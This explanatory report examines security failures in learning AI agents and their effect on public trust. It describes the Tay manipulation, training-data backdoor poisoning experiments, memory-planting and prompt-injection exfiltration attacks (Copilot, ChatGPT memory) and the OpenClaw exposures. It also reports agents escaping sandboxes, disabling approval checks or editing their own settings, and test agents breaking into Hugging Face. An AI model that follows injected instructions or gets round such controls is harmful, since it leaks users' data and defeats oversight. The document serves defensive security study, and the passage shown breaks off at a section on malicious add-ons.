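# Security failures in learning AI agents and their effect on public trust

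## What learning agents, security controls and trust are

A learning agent is software that acts through tools, accounts or messages and whose behaviour comes from training or stored experience. Examples include an assistant that answers someone's email, a program that writes and runs code, and a chatbot that posts on a social network. A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits unauthorised actions, such as an access right, a check on incoming files or a log. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when they would lose something if it failed.

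For at least ten years, companies have built, tested and released learning agents without adequate controls. In March 2016, Twitter users steered Microsoft's chatbot Tay into hate speech. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) attributes that failure to missing security measures. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People who hear about such failures have to decide whether to give an agent access to their own mail, money or work, usually without being able to inspect its security.

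### One request, start to finish

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers on agent security, divides an agent into a model, a memory, a set of tools and the environment those tools reach. Suppose Ruth asks her email assistant to find the plumber's invoice and reply that she will pay on Friday. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, puts together one long text: the developer's standing instructions, Ruth's request, a list of available tools, and any saved notes that seem relevant, such as how she likes to sign off. This text is the input to the model, a program trained to continue text.

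The model outputs text requesting a tool action, in this case a search of the mailbox for an invoice. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the messages it finds to the text, and the model continues from there. After a few rounds, the model requests the tool that sends mail, and the scaffolding uses it to send the plumber an email promising payment in Ruth's name.

Some of an agent's actions, such as searching, bring in information, and others, such as sending a message, change something outside the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent reaches or affects anything worth protecting. These include file access, commands, network traffic and changes to saved state. If a check stops a bad plan at this boundary, the paper does not count the plan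 as a security violation.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice in which the US standards institute asked for advice, defines the category more narrowly. It covers systems that combine a generative model with scaffolding and tools, and excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously.

### Where learning enters

Most of what the model does comes from training, in which developers adjust its numerical weights using large collections of text and examples. They may train it again later on new material, including conversations with users, and release the updated weights. An agent with saved memory stores notes, which the scaffolding adds to the model's input in later sessions without changing the weights.

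Anyone who can write to any of these stores can change what the agent does. Data poisoning means putting harmful material in the data a system learns from to change its behaviour. Poisoned training data can create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. An attacker can also poison an agent's memory simply by adding a false note about what the user wants.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a flaw of the second sort that the ChatGPT app for Mac once had. Text from an untrusted document or website could enter the app's saved memories and make the app send the user's later conversations to an outsider's server. The app had no control to keep third-party text out of those memories, which it treated as the user's own preferences, and none to restrict which servers it could contact. An assistant that forgets everything at the end of a session would not have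 carried the planted text into the next one, but it would also have lost useful preferences, such as how the user signs letters.

### Why such systems are harder to secure

A programmer who writes a mail filter specifies what it will do in code that a reviewer can read. An Android developer can likewise pick an app's permissions from a fixed list for the user to approve, because the app performs a fixed set of tasks. An agent like Ruth's assistant has no fixed set of tasks. It answers a plumber today and may fill in a visa form tomorrow, so its permissions have to depend on the task, which is described only in a sentence or two of ordinary language.

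The permissions a task needs can depend on how the agent does it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a service hosted by another organisation. The person who asked for the report may never have considered whether to allow sharing the records this way.

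The other difficulty is that instructions and data reach the model in one stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparing language models with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which puts whatever the visitor types into a slot that the database never treats as a command. Language models have no such slot. They receive a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. If the plumber's email contains a line asking for Ruth's bank statements, that line arrives in the same form as Ruth's own request. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

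David C thinks that developers may never fully eliminate the problem. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model, though it says such defences can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks. Its evidence is that attackers kept defeating the defences of image classifiers, and later those of language models.

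A blanket rule against following instructions in emails would not solve the problem either, because users often want their agents to follow some of them. Ruth may well expect the assistant to open the plumber's payment link or complete the attached form. Developers lack a precise rule for which new instructions an agent may act on.

Kim and colleagues find a general trade-off between flexibility and security. They place agents on seven scales, including how much the agent relies on outside data, how much sensitive material it can reach, and whether it can act or only read. An email assistant is towards the exposed end of all three because strangers write much of its input, the mailbox holds its owner's private messages, and the assistant can send email. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which covers the responses to NIST's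 notice, reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

### What security controls do

NIST's glossary defines a *security control* as a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. For Ruth, this means that outsiders cannot read her mail, nobody alters or deletes it without her permission, and she can access it when she needs it. "Safeguard" is a broader term for any protection against harmful behaviour, including the refusals that developers train into a model. NIST treats the two terms as synonyms, but distinguishing them is useful for agents because a trained refusal depends on the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead.

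Controls differ in what they are for:

| Purpose | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Prevent an unauthorised action | The mail software rejects any recipient Ruth has not approved |
| Detect an attempt or a breach | A log records every message opened and every tool call that failed |
| Limit the damage | The assistant can open this month's mail only, and runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach |
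| Recover afterwards | Ruth can restore deleted messages and erase a planted memory |

Detection is more useful with agents than it may seem. Attackers usually need several tries, as David C points out, so failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack. Recovery is limited, because Ruth cannot take back a message that a stranger has already read.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for good security controls, two of which still recur throughout the literature on agents.

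Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. To answer the plumber, the assistant needs to read one conversation and send one reply to one address. It does not need to delete mail or open messages from the bank. The rule limits the damage when the assistant goes wrong, but does not prevent it from going wrong. David C recommends a version for language models that came out of an exchange between two software developers. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. A stranger has no right to use Ruth's sending tool, so the assistant should not have access to it while reading a stranger's mail. This makes the assistant less convenient, because the plumber may be a stranger too, and the assistant could not send a reply while reading the plumber's message.

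Complete mediation is the rule that every request for a protected resource must be checked. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with one door and a guard. They also warn against relying on remembered approvals, which matters when an agent acts after a delay. If a user approves a reply at noon and changes her mind at two, a message queued for five o'clock must be checked again before it is sent. The rule also fails if the agent has another way to send information out, such as a web tool whose requests nobody checks.

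Security engineers call the guard a reference monitor. It compares each request with a policy and permits or rejects it. It has to be impossible to bypass and hard to tamper with, and it should be simple enough for people to examine. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, puts the monitor outside the model, because a check written into the model's instructions can be defeated by the same injection that triggers the forbidden action. A second language model acting as guard is open to similar manipulation. In Ruth's case, the monitor would be a few lines of conventional code that check the recipient's address and the attachments, regardless of any reasons the model generates for sending them.

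A reference monitor can correctly enforce a policy that is itself wrong. If Ruth's settings allow any message to the plumber, the monitor will let through a reply that promises him double the amount.

Zhou and Zhang also stress that permission to read data differs from permission to pass it on. Information-flow control enforces this distinction by labelling data by source and sensitivity and applying rules on where it may go. Saltzer and Schroeder called the idea "putting strings on information". Their example was a taxpayer who gives income figures to an adviser but does not want them to reach a firm that compiles mailing lists. In the assistant, mail from the bank could be labelled "private" and mail from strangers "untrusted". One rule would keep private material from going to outside addresses, and another would keep untrusted text from determining the recipient.

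A language model blends everything it takes in, and nobody can yet tell reliably which parts of the input shaped a given sentence. It is therefore safest to give the output the labels of all the inputs. Once the assistant has read one message from the bank and one from a stranger, whatever it writes is labelled both private and untrusted, and strict rules would stop it from sending anything. Designers can allow exceptions by letting someone release a particular item or vouch for a source, but a person or a policy must authorise each one. Security engineers count the human operator among the weak points of a system because people approve things they have not understood.

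### Trust and trustworthiness

Even a careful developer cannot show that a system is secure the way they can show that it is fast. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that a secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that it does would mean anticipating every threat. Flaws in protection also tend not to show up in normal use, because normal users do not try to get around the protections. Someone could use a badly protected assistant happily for a year and learn a good deal about its grammar but almost nothing about its security.

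This is why a user's trust in a system may not match its trustworthiness. Trustworthiness means the properties of a system that justify relying on it, whether or not anyone does. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a characteristic of the user and trustworthiness as a characteristic of the system. It adds that trustworthiness is relative to a task. The same assistant may be trustworthy for sorting newsletters but not for paying invoices. Trust also varies with the stakes and changes with experience. It changes with the system's reputation too, so an incident that happened to someone else can affect it.

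Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual trustworthiness. People can trust a system too much or too little. Ruth might give an assistant with no reference monitor access to her whole mailbox, and lose her bank statements. Or she might refuse a tightly confined assistant because of something she read about a different product, and keep spending her evenings on email. The first mistake may be reported in the news, but the second leaves little record, so counting incidents will not show how common it is.

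Steinmetz and colleagues try to help users calibrate their trust in a system by grading what its developers know and disclose about it on five dimensions, including safety and security. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), which deals with the public at large, deliberately leaves "trustworthy" undefined and holds that any account of how AI becomes trustworthy must relate to what the public would mean by the word. Someone who mainly worries about losing control of a machine may learn little from a grade for resistance to data poisoning.

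### An early warning, and what it left open

The worry that failures would damage AI's public standing dates back to 2016, the year Microsoft released the chatbot Tay. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out research problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They warned that even small accidents "could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems". The word "justified" implies that people would be right to trust the systems less if the systems deserved less trust.

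Their warning concerned accidents, and they listed security, meaning what an adversary can do to a system, as a separate but related topic. The two now overlap. Security controls failed when agents broke into Hugging Face, even though no outside attacker directed them. By 2026 NIST was warning that security risks in agents might "undermine consumer confidence" and slow adoption, and Riggs and colleagues found that respondents widely regarded security concerns as already a barrier to adoption. Both findings reflect the expectations of experts and interested parties, and neither measures how the public responds.

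In this field, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, while a vulnerability is a weakness that nobody has yet exploited. A fall in trust after an incident may correct an earlier excess. It is an error if it goes further than the evidence warrants or extends to systems that do not share the fault. When the failure of one AI system changes how people judge others, researchers call the change a spillover. Some spillover is reasonable, because prompt injection affects language models generally.

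The other open question is whether better security can raise trust again. Trust repair is anything done to restore trust after a failure, such as an apology, an explanation or a demonstrated fix. A company could tighten every permission in Ruth's assistant without her noticing, and a fix that nobody can see may do little to restore trust. This is why there is interest in assurance, which is evidence about a system's security that people outside its developer can check. Saltzer and Schroeder already wanted designs to be open, partly so that sceptical users could confirm for themselves that a system was adequate, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that public trust in AI requires the same openness. But most of Ruth's neighbours will never read a design document, so studies of people like them are needed to find out whether such evidence changes their minds.

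## Failures through what a system learns from its users and data

A security failure in a learning agent may start long before anyone notices its effect. Suppose a visitor tells the chatbot on a town library's website that the library closes at noon on Saturdays, when it actually closes at five.

### From a message to a later answer

At first, the false closing time can affect only the conversation where the visitor typed it. If the software then deletes the conversation, the error disappears with it.

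The software might instead save a note about Saturdays. If it uses the same notes for every visitor, the next person who asks may get the wrong answer. The library could also collect a month of conversations and retrain the model on them. One false remark among thousands would probably change the weights very little, but the same remark from many accounts could change them a lot.

The library can check the message when it arrives, before storing it or training on it, and again when the chatbot answers. The check before storage matters most for learning because the library can still see who supplied the information, whereas a retrained model's weights don't record which messages changed them. A check on outgoing answers could compare the closing time with the official timetable, but most answers have no comparable reference to check them against.

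### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as a research project on conversation. The chatbot answered messages on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe in the style of a young American woman, for an audience aged 18 to 24. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, its initial training used anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

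The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from posts on Twitter and 4chan, an anonymous message board. 4chan users started a thread about Tay at 11 a.m. and spent hours trying to provoke it, mostly without success. At about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

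By the evening, Tay had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known game developer. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, which is about 100 a minute over roughly 16 hours. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of the launch and deleted many of the offensive tweets, but screenshots kept circulating.

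Microsoft first attributed Tay's replies to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson then told eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* quotes him as writing that the company had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many types of abuse, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". PC World pointed out that he did not explain how the attack worked. Microsoft had also declined to tell NPR how it wrote Tay's algorithm (WBOI, 2016). On 30 March the company accidentally put Tay back online during a test, and the account got stuck in a loop of repeated tweets before Microsoft took it down again.

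Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that Tay apparently had no automatic filter for specific terms such as racist labels. However, *Exploring Possibility Space* found what looked like a fixed rule for messages about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, so Tay did have some filtering by topic. Ingram also reported that the AI expert Azeem Azhar suggested a list of blocked words, a narrower range of replies, and human moderation for the first few days. At 100 tweets a minute, moderators would have slowed the service drastically, a drawback that Azhar accepted. A list of blocked words would have been easy to add, but it would have missed offensive statements made of ordinary words, such as Tay's answer "It was made up" when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened.

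### How much Tay learned

Many accounts say that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the case as data poisoning. According to its entry, users skewed Tay's data with the "repeat after me" command, and Tay then produced similar language unprompted in conversations with innocent users. Reason (2016) drew the same conclusion from a developer's remark on launch day that Tay would get better at responding as people talked to it.

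That remark describes what the developers intended, which is weak evidence of what happened in a few chaotic hours. Exploring Possibility Space at first also claimed that Tay had absorbed the planted phrases and reused them, but withdrew the claim after a search for examples found none. In the cases it could trace, Tay repeated the text once, straight after the command, and hostile users then spread screenshots. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that the command was a hand-written rule left over from an older chatbot library, which ordinary quality checks should have removed. If so, Tay did not need to learn anything to post its worst tweets.

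Repetition does not explain all of Tay's replies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody had told it to repeat that, and the answer about the Holocaust does not look like a repeated phrase either. Such replies could have come equally well from the data Microsoft used before the launch or from that day's messages. Exploring Possibility Space describes the Gervais tweet as looking like a typical computer-generated sentence, which joins ideas from a large body of text that do not belong together. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay both called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism. Either source could explain this, since Tay was receiving messages of both kinds.

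An investigator with Microsoft's logs could trace the source of each offensive tweet by comparing it with the message it answered, the original training data and everything Tay had received since its launch. Judging by the public evidence, the repeat command explains many of the worst tweets, but nobody has shown that Tay learned the others from its attackers. The ATLAS entry is worded with more certainty than this evidence supports.

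Removing one command would have stopped Tay from repeating users' words. But if Tay was also learning from abuse, Microsoft needed to check messages before Tay learned from them and to be able to undo their effects.

### Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3

In South Korea, the chatbot Lee Luda caused a scandal in January 2021, although nobody had tampered with its training data. Its developer, the start-up Scatter Lab, had built it from private conversations on the messaging app KakaoTalk that people had submitted to the company's other apps, one of which gave dating advice. According to a Yonhap report in the AI Incident Database, the company used 9.4 billion conversations from about 600,000 people without their consent. Verdict reported that the data included information on 200,000 children under 14, and that some of the training data later appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

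Scatter Lab's chatbot Lee Luda, which played a 20-year-old student, attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Kim's *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Korea Times, 2021) reported that its answers also contained the names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used the app. In April 2021 the country's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations, its first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. A Seoul court ruled on a class action over the same data in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

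Before training its chatbot, Scatter Lab did not adequately check that the people in the conversations had agreed to this use of their data or that their personal details had been removed. A filter on the chatbot's replies might have caught the account numbers, which follow a recognisable format, but names are harder to catch because many legitimate replies contain them.

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. The chatbot could search the internet, had a long-term memory and was supposed to improve through conversations with the public. As precautions, Meta required users to be over 18, to acknowledge that the chatbot might make offensive statements and to agree not to provoke such statements deliberately (Meta AI, 2022). Within days, users were publishing replies from the chatbot that contained antisemitic stereotypes or claimed that Donald Trump was still president.

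Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called some of the replies "painful to see" and defended public testing as necessary. According to her figures, quoted in Information Age, users had given feedback on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages and flagged 0.11% as inappropriate. That is only about 290 messages, but a few screenshots are enough for a news story. The rate also excludes offensive replies that nobody reported, and only a quarter of participants gave feedback.

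These remarks probably came from BlenderBot 3's original training data and material from the web rather than from the public, because Meta was collecting conversations for a later round of training. Meta lacked a reliable check on outgoing replies, and a user's promise to behave could not block them.

Delaying the update gave Meta time to sort the conversations. Its researchers later trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations that adults in the United States had chosen to share. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes a technique that uses people's corrections to discourage poor or unsafe replies. The new version gave safer responses in difficult conversations, and people preferred talking to it. Public conversations can therefore make a chatbot safer if the developer first separates helpful users from hostile ones.

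### Capping messages from each account

A small group can strongly influence what a chatbot learns by sending many more messages than other users. Suppose a developer plans to train a chatbot on 10,000 messages. If 50 hostile accounts send 100 messages each and ordinary users send the rest, the hostile accounts supply half the data.

The developer now uses at most five messages from each account. If no ordinary user has sent more than five, all of the ordinary users' messages remain. The 50 hostile accounts keep 250 messages out of a new total of 5,250, so their share falls from 50% to about 5%.

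In general, if there are *h* hostile accounts, a cap of *c* messages each and *m* ordinary messages, and every hostile account reaches the cap, the hostile share is *hc* / (*hc* + *m*). The cap fixes *c*, but the attackers can raise *h* by opening new accounts:

| Hostile accounts | Hostile messages under the cap | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 4.8% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

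The group would need 1,000 accounts instead of 50 to supply half the data again, so the cap's protection depends largely on how hard it is to open an account. A developer could make fake accounts harder to use by excluding accounts less than a month old from training, but this would also exclude genuine newcomers. A cap of five would also discard much of what the most enthusiastic users write, because real users vary more than the example assumes.

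A cap on training data would not have stopped people from using Tay's repeat command, which worked on a single message. A cap also does not filter messages by content, so the 250 hostile messages are still in the data. Research on large language models suggests that even a small share may be harmful.

### Poisoned training data in large models

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier experiments on data poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. If attackers did need a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more.

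Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

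The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They gave each model 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations, which measures how improbable a sequence of words is. When perplexity rose by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down.

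Planting 250 documents in the training text reliably poisoned models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 in each, while 100 documents did not reliably poison any of them. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that text would have had to plant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. In Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, the smallest model reacted last and least, so greater size offered no protection.

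A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. The same was true of fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests, so a developer who tested it only without the trigger would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

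Souly and colleagues did not show that an outsider could poison a finished commercial product. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that normally follows, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Their largest model was also small by commercial standards; BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion parameters three years earlier. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching an agent to take a specific harmful action only in certain circumstances may or may not require many more poisoned examples.

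The seriousness of the result depends partly on how easily an attacker can get documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the attacker's main difficulty, and that defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to an attack. But Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. Inspection is also hard if the defender must find 250 documents among hundreds of billions of tokens without knowing the trigger.

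### Planted memories

Saved memory is easier to attack, since one false note may be enough. OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). That same month, a flaw that let outside text into the Mac app's saved memories became public. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it and named it SpAIware.

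According to TechSpot, OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report because it considered the problem a safety issue, not a security issue. About a month later he submitted another report with a working demonstration, and OpenAI issued a fix that TechSpot calls partial. The first decision is easier to understand if one thinks of a false memory as a wrong answer that persists, but the demonstration showed that a false memory could also leak conversations.

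These accounts describe a researcher's demonstration and mention no victims, so SpAIware is a vulnerability, not an incident. The weakness extended beyond one version of the Mac app. MITRE ATLAS lists another case, in which researchers used an email or a document to plant memories in a ChatGPT account connected to a mailbox. ChatGPT then collected email contents and contact addresses. Both cases began with prompt injection.

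A planted memory normally affects only one user, while everyone who uses a model is exposed to the effects of its poisoned training data. Planted memories are also easier to find, because users can read them and delete them. SC Media reported that Rehberger advised people to review their stored memories regularly. This is sensible but unreliable as a main defence, because people must remember to check and must recognise a note they did not write.

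### Source checks, review and rollback

A source check establishes where material came from and whether that source should be allowed to influence the system. In ChatGPT's memory, this could mean saving a preference only when the user states or confirms it, never because it appears on a web page. For Lee Luda, it would have meant asking whether people had consented. PromptRiskDB, which reprints material from ATLAS, recommends recording each dataset's origin and using digital signatures to detect altered files. A signature can show that a file has not changed since signing, but it does not reveal poisoned data that was already there. Source checks can also miss malicious edits on reputable sites.

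Developers therefore also need to review what a system will learn from before each update. They can remove personal details, look for suspicious groups of near-identical messages and hold back anything that needs a person's judgement. People can read a sample of a chatbot's conversations, but nobody can read 260 billion tokens of training data, so automatic filters do most of this work for large models. After training, developers can compare the new version with the old one before releasing it. Standard tests can miss a backdoor, so developers also have to search for unusual behaviour. Review takes time, which developers don't have if a chatbot learns from each message immediately.

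Rollback means returning to a version from before the harmful material arrived. To do this, the developer needs dated copies of the model and its memory, and a log of what went into each. Deleting a bad note from memory is quick, but undoing poisoned training may mean repeating weeks of expensive computation. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data is not a reliable alternative. When Souly and colleagues tried this on the language-switching backdoor, the effect weakened slowly, and by different amounts depending on how they had planted it.

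A hobbyist whose comment appears in Exploring Possibility Space had a similar experience on a small scale. His chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after he switched it on, and he traced them to one abusive user through the logs. He left it running to see whether it would recover. Months later it was much less racist but still occasionally made such remarks. Restoring an earlier copy would have removed them at once, but it would also have erased everything the chatbot had learned since from other people.

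## Failures through hidden instructions and excessive permissions

A prompt injection can misdirect an agent during a single task, so an agent can harm its user even if it has learned nothing false. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

Johann Rehberger, who found the ChatGPT memory flaw, also found one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could send someone a message containing hidden instructions. When the recipient asked Copilot to summarize the message, Copilot would follow the instructions to search for private emails and put what it found into a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) mention EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in the same product that could expose data without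 any action by the user.

The attacker had no access to the mailbox, but Copilot did because it ran with the user's permissions. The mail system could not distinguish a search the user wanted from one the attacker had requested. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

When an AI assistant mistakenly follows a hidden instruction, the harm depends on what the assistant is permitted to do. Suppose an attacker sends Ruth an email containing a hidden request for her bank statements. If her assistant can only read that email and summarise it, the worst result is a misleading summary. An assistant that can search her mailbox and send mail could send the attacker the statements, and one that can run commands on her laptop could give the attacker control of it.

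Permissions also matter because attackers can keep trying. If each email containing a hidden instruction independently has a 1% chance of fooling the model, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Halving the chance per email lowers this to about 39%. Removing the sending tool prevents leaks by email however often the model is fooled, though data may still leak in other ways, as Copilot's link shows.

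### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on agents and lists the security principles each one broke. The authors call the attacks recent and representative but do not explain how they chose them. Ten come from Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red, which is also listed among the authors' affiliations. The other, an attack on the code editor Cursor, comes from the security company Zenity. The paper reports no victims, so these cases are better described as vulnerabilities than as incidents.

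The paper uses two principles besides least privilege, complete mediation and information flow. Tamper resistance means an attacker cannot alter the parts of a system that enforce its rules. The "human weak link" principle requires designers to plan for people approving or configuring things wrongly.

The paper classifies the attacks twice, in a summary table and in written case descriptions, and the two classifications do not fully agree. Below, "yes" means that both name the principle.

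| System | What an attacker could gain | Least privilege | Tamper resistance | Complete mediation | Information flow | Human weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private emails | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Devin, a coding agent (first flaw) | The agent's files | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| ChatGPT's memory | Later conversations | Description only | Yes | – | Yes | – |
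| Amp, a coding agent | Control of a developer's computer | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | The user's account | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Command-line tools that use a language model | Data from the user's computer | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent | Personal details from a logged-in website | – | – | – | Yes | Table only |
| Devin (second flaw) | Stored secrets | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
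| Cursor | Project secrets and cloud credentials | Yes | Description only | Description only | Yes | – |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Access keys | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Agents that operate a computer's screen | Control of that computer | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Total in the summary table | | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Total in the case descriptions | | 7 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 1 |

The two versions classify ChatGPT's memory, Operator and Cursor differently. The differences change each total by at most one, but they show how much the classification depends on judgement. Neither version lists Cursor under the human weak link, although the attack on it worked only if a developer had turned off approval requests.

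Information flow comes up in all eleven cases partly because, in the paper, the principle covers both private data getting out and a stranger's instructions getting in, and every prompt injection involves the second. The principle will therefore come up often in a collection drawn mainly from one specialist in prompt injection, and the collection's totals are weak evidence of how common each failure is among agents in general.

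The cases show how permissions can fail. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. Amp could edit its own settings, including the list of commands it could run without asking. In each case, a single gap was enough to get round the developer's limits. The paper concludes that developers should enforce such limits outside the model.

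### OpenClaw

In early 2026, many people installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent with few such limits. It is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and connects to services such as email, calendars and smart-home devices. Its Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, renamed it twice in the last week of January, from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw.

MITRE (2026), which runs the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, investigated OpenClaw that February. It found that a single agent could have full access to the computer's files, stored credentials and the network, and needed no approval even to delete files. OpenClaw's memory stored the user's commands and text from web pages in the same way, without recording which to trust. In a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, one malicious web page planted lasting instructions in the agent and gave an outsider continuing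 control of it.

Some owners also left their agent's control page open to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 reachable installations on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Other counts are higher:

- Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, observed more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.
- Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, cite 55,561 from the search engine Shodan.
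- *ASTELD* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 500,000 for late March.

OpenClaw was spreading quickly, so later counts should be higher. A two-week count can also include the same installation twice if its address changes. Even so, the last figure is about nine times Shodan's, and *ASTELD* takes it from other sources.

Censys and SiliconANGLE (2026) disagree about who was responsible for the exposure. According to Censys, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends a protected connection for remote use. SiliconANGLE reported that the default settings opened the control page to the internet. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to cloud hosting, users' choices and misconfigured containers (the packages in which people often run such software). If Censys is right about the default, many owners must have removed the protection themselves,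 perhaps without realising it.

Most of the reachable control pages that Censys found still required an access token, which works like a password. *ASTELD* reports that attackers could directly take over more than 15,000 of those it counted, or about 3%, through known flaws. MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages in January, read credentials for connected services and gained full control inside an agent's container. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* reports that more than 1,800 installations leaked data, but this figure comes from an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

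One flaw let an attacker steal the token if the user clicked a malicious link, even when the agent was not reachable from the internet. MITRE found that the attacker could then switch off requests for the user's approval and escape the sandbox. As with Amp, anyone who controlled the agent could change the settings meant to restrain it. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in a version dated 29 January, but Techzine reported that most of the exposed installations were running older versions.

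### Malicious add-ons

MITRE's investigators classed most of the techniques they examined as "demonstrated". One that they classed as "realized" was the use of malicious add-ons.

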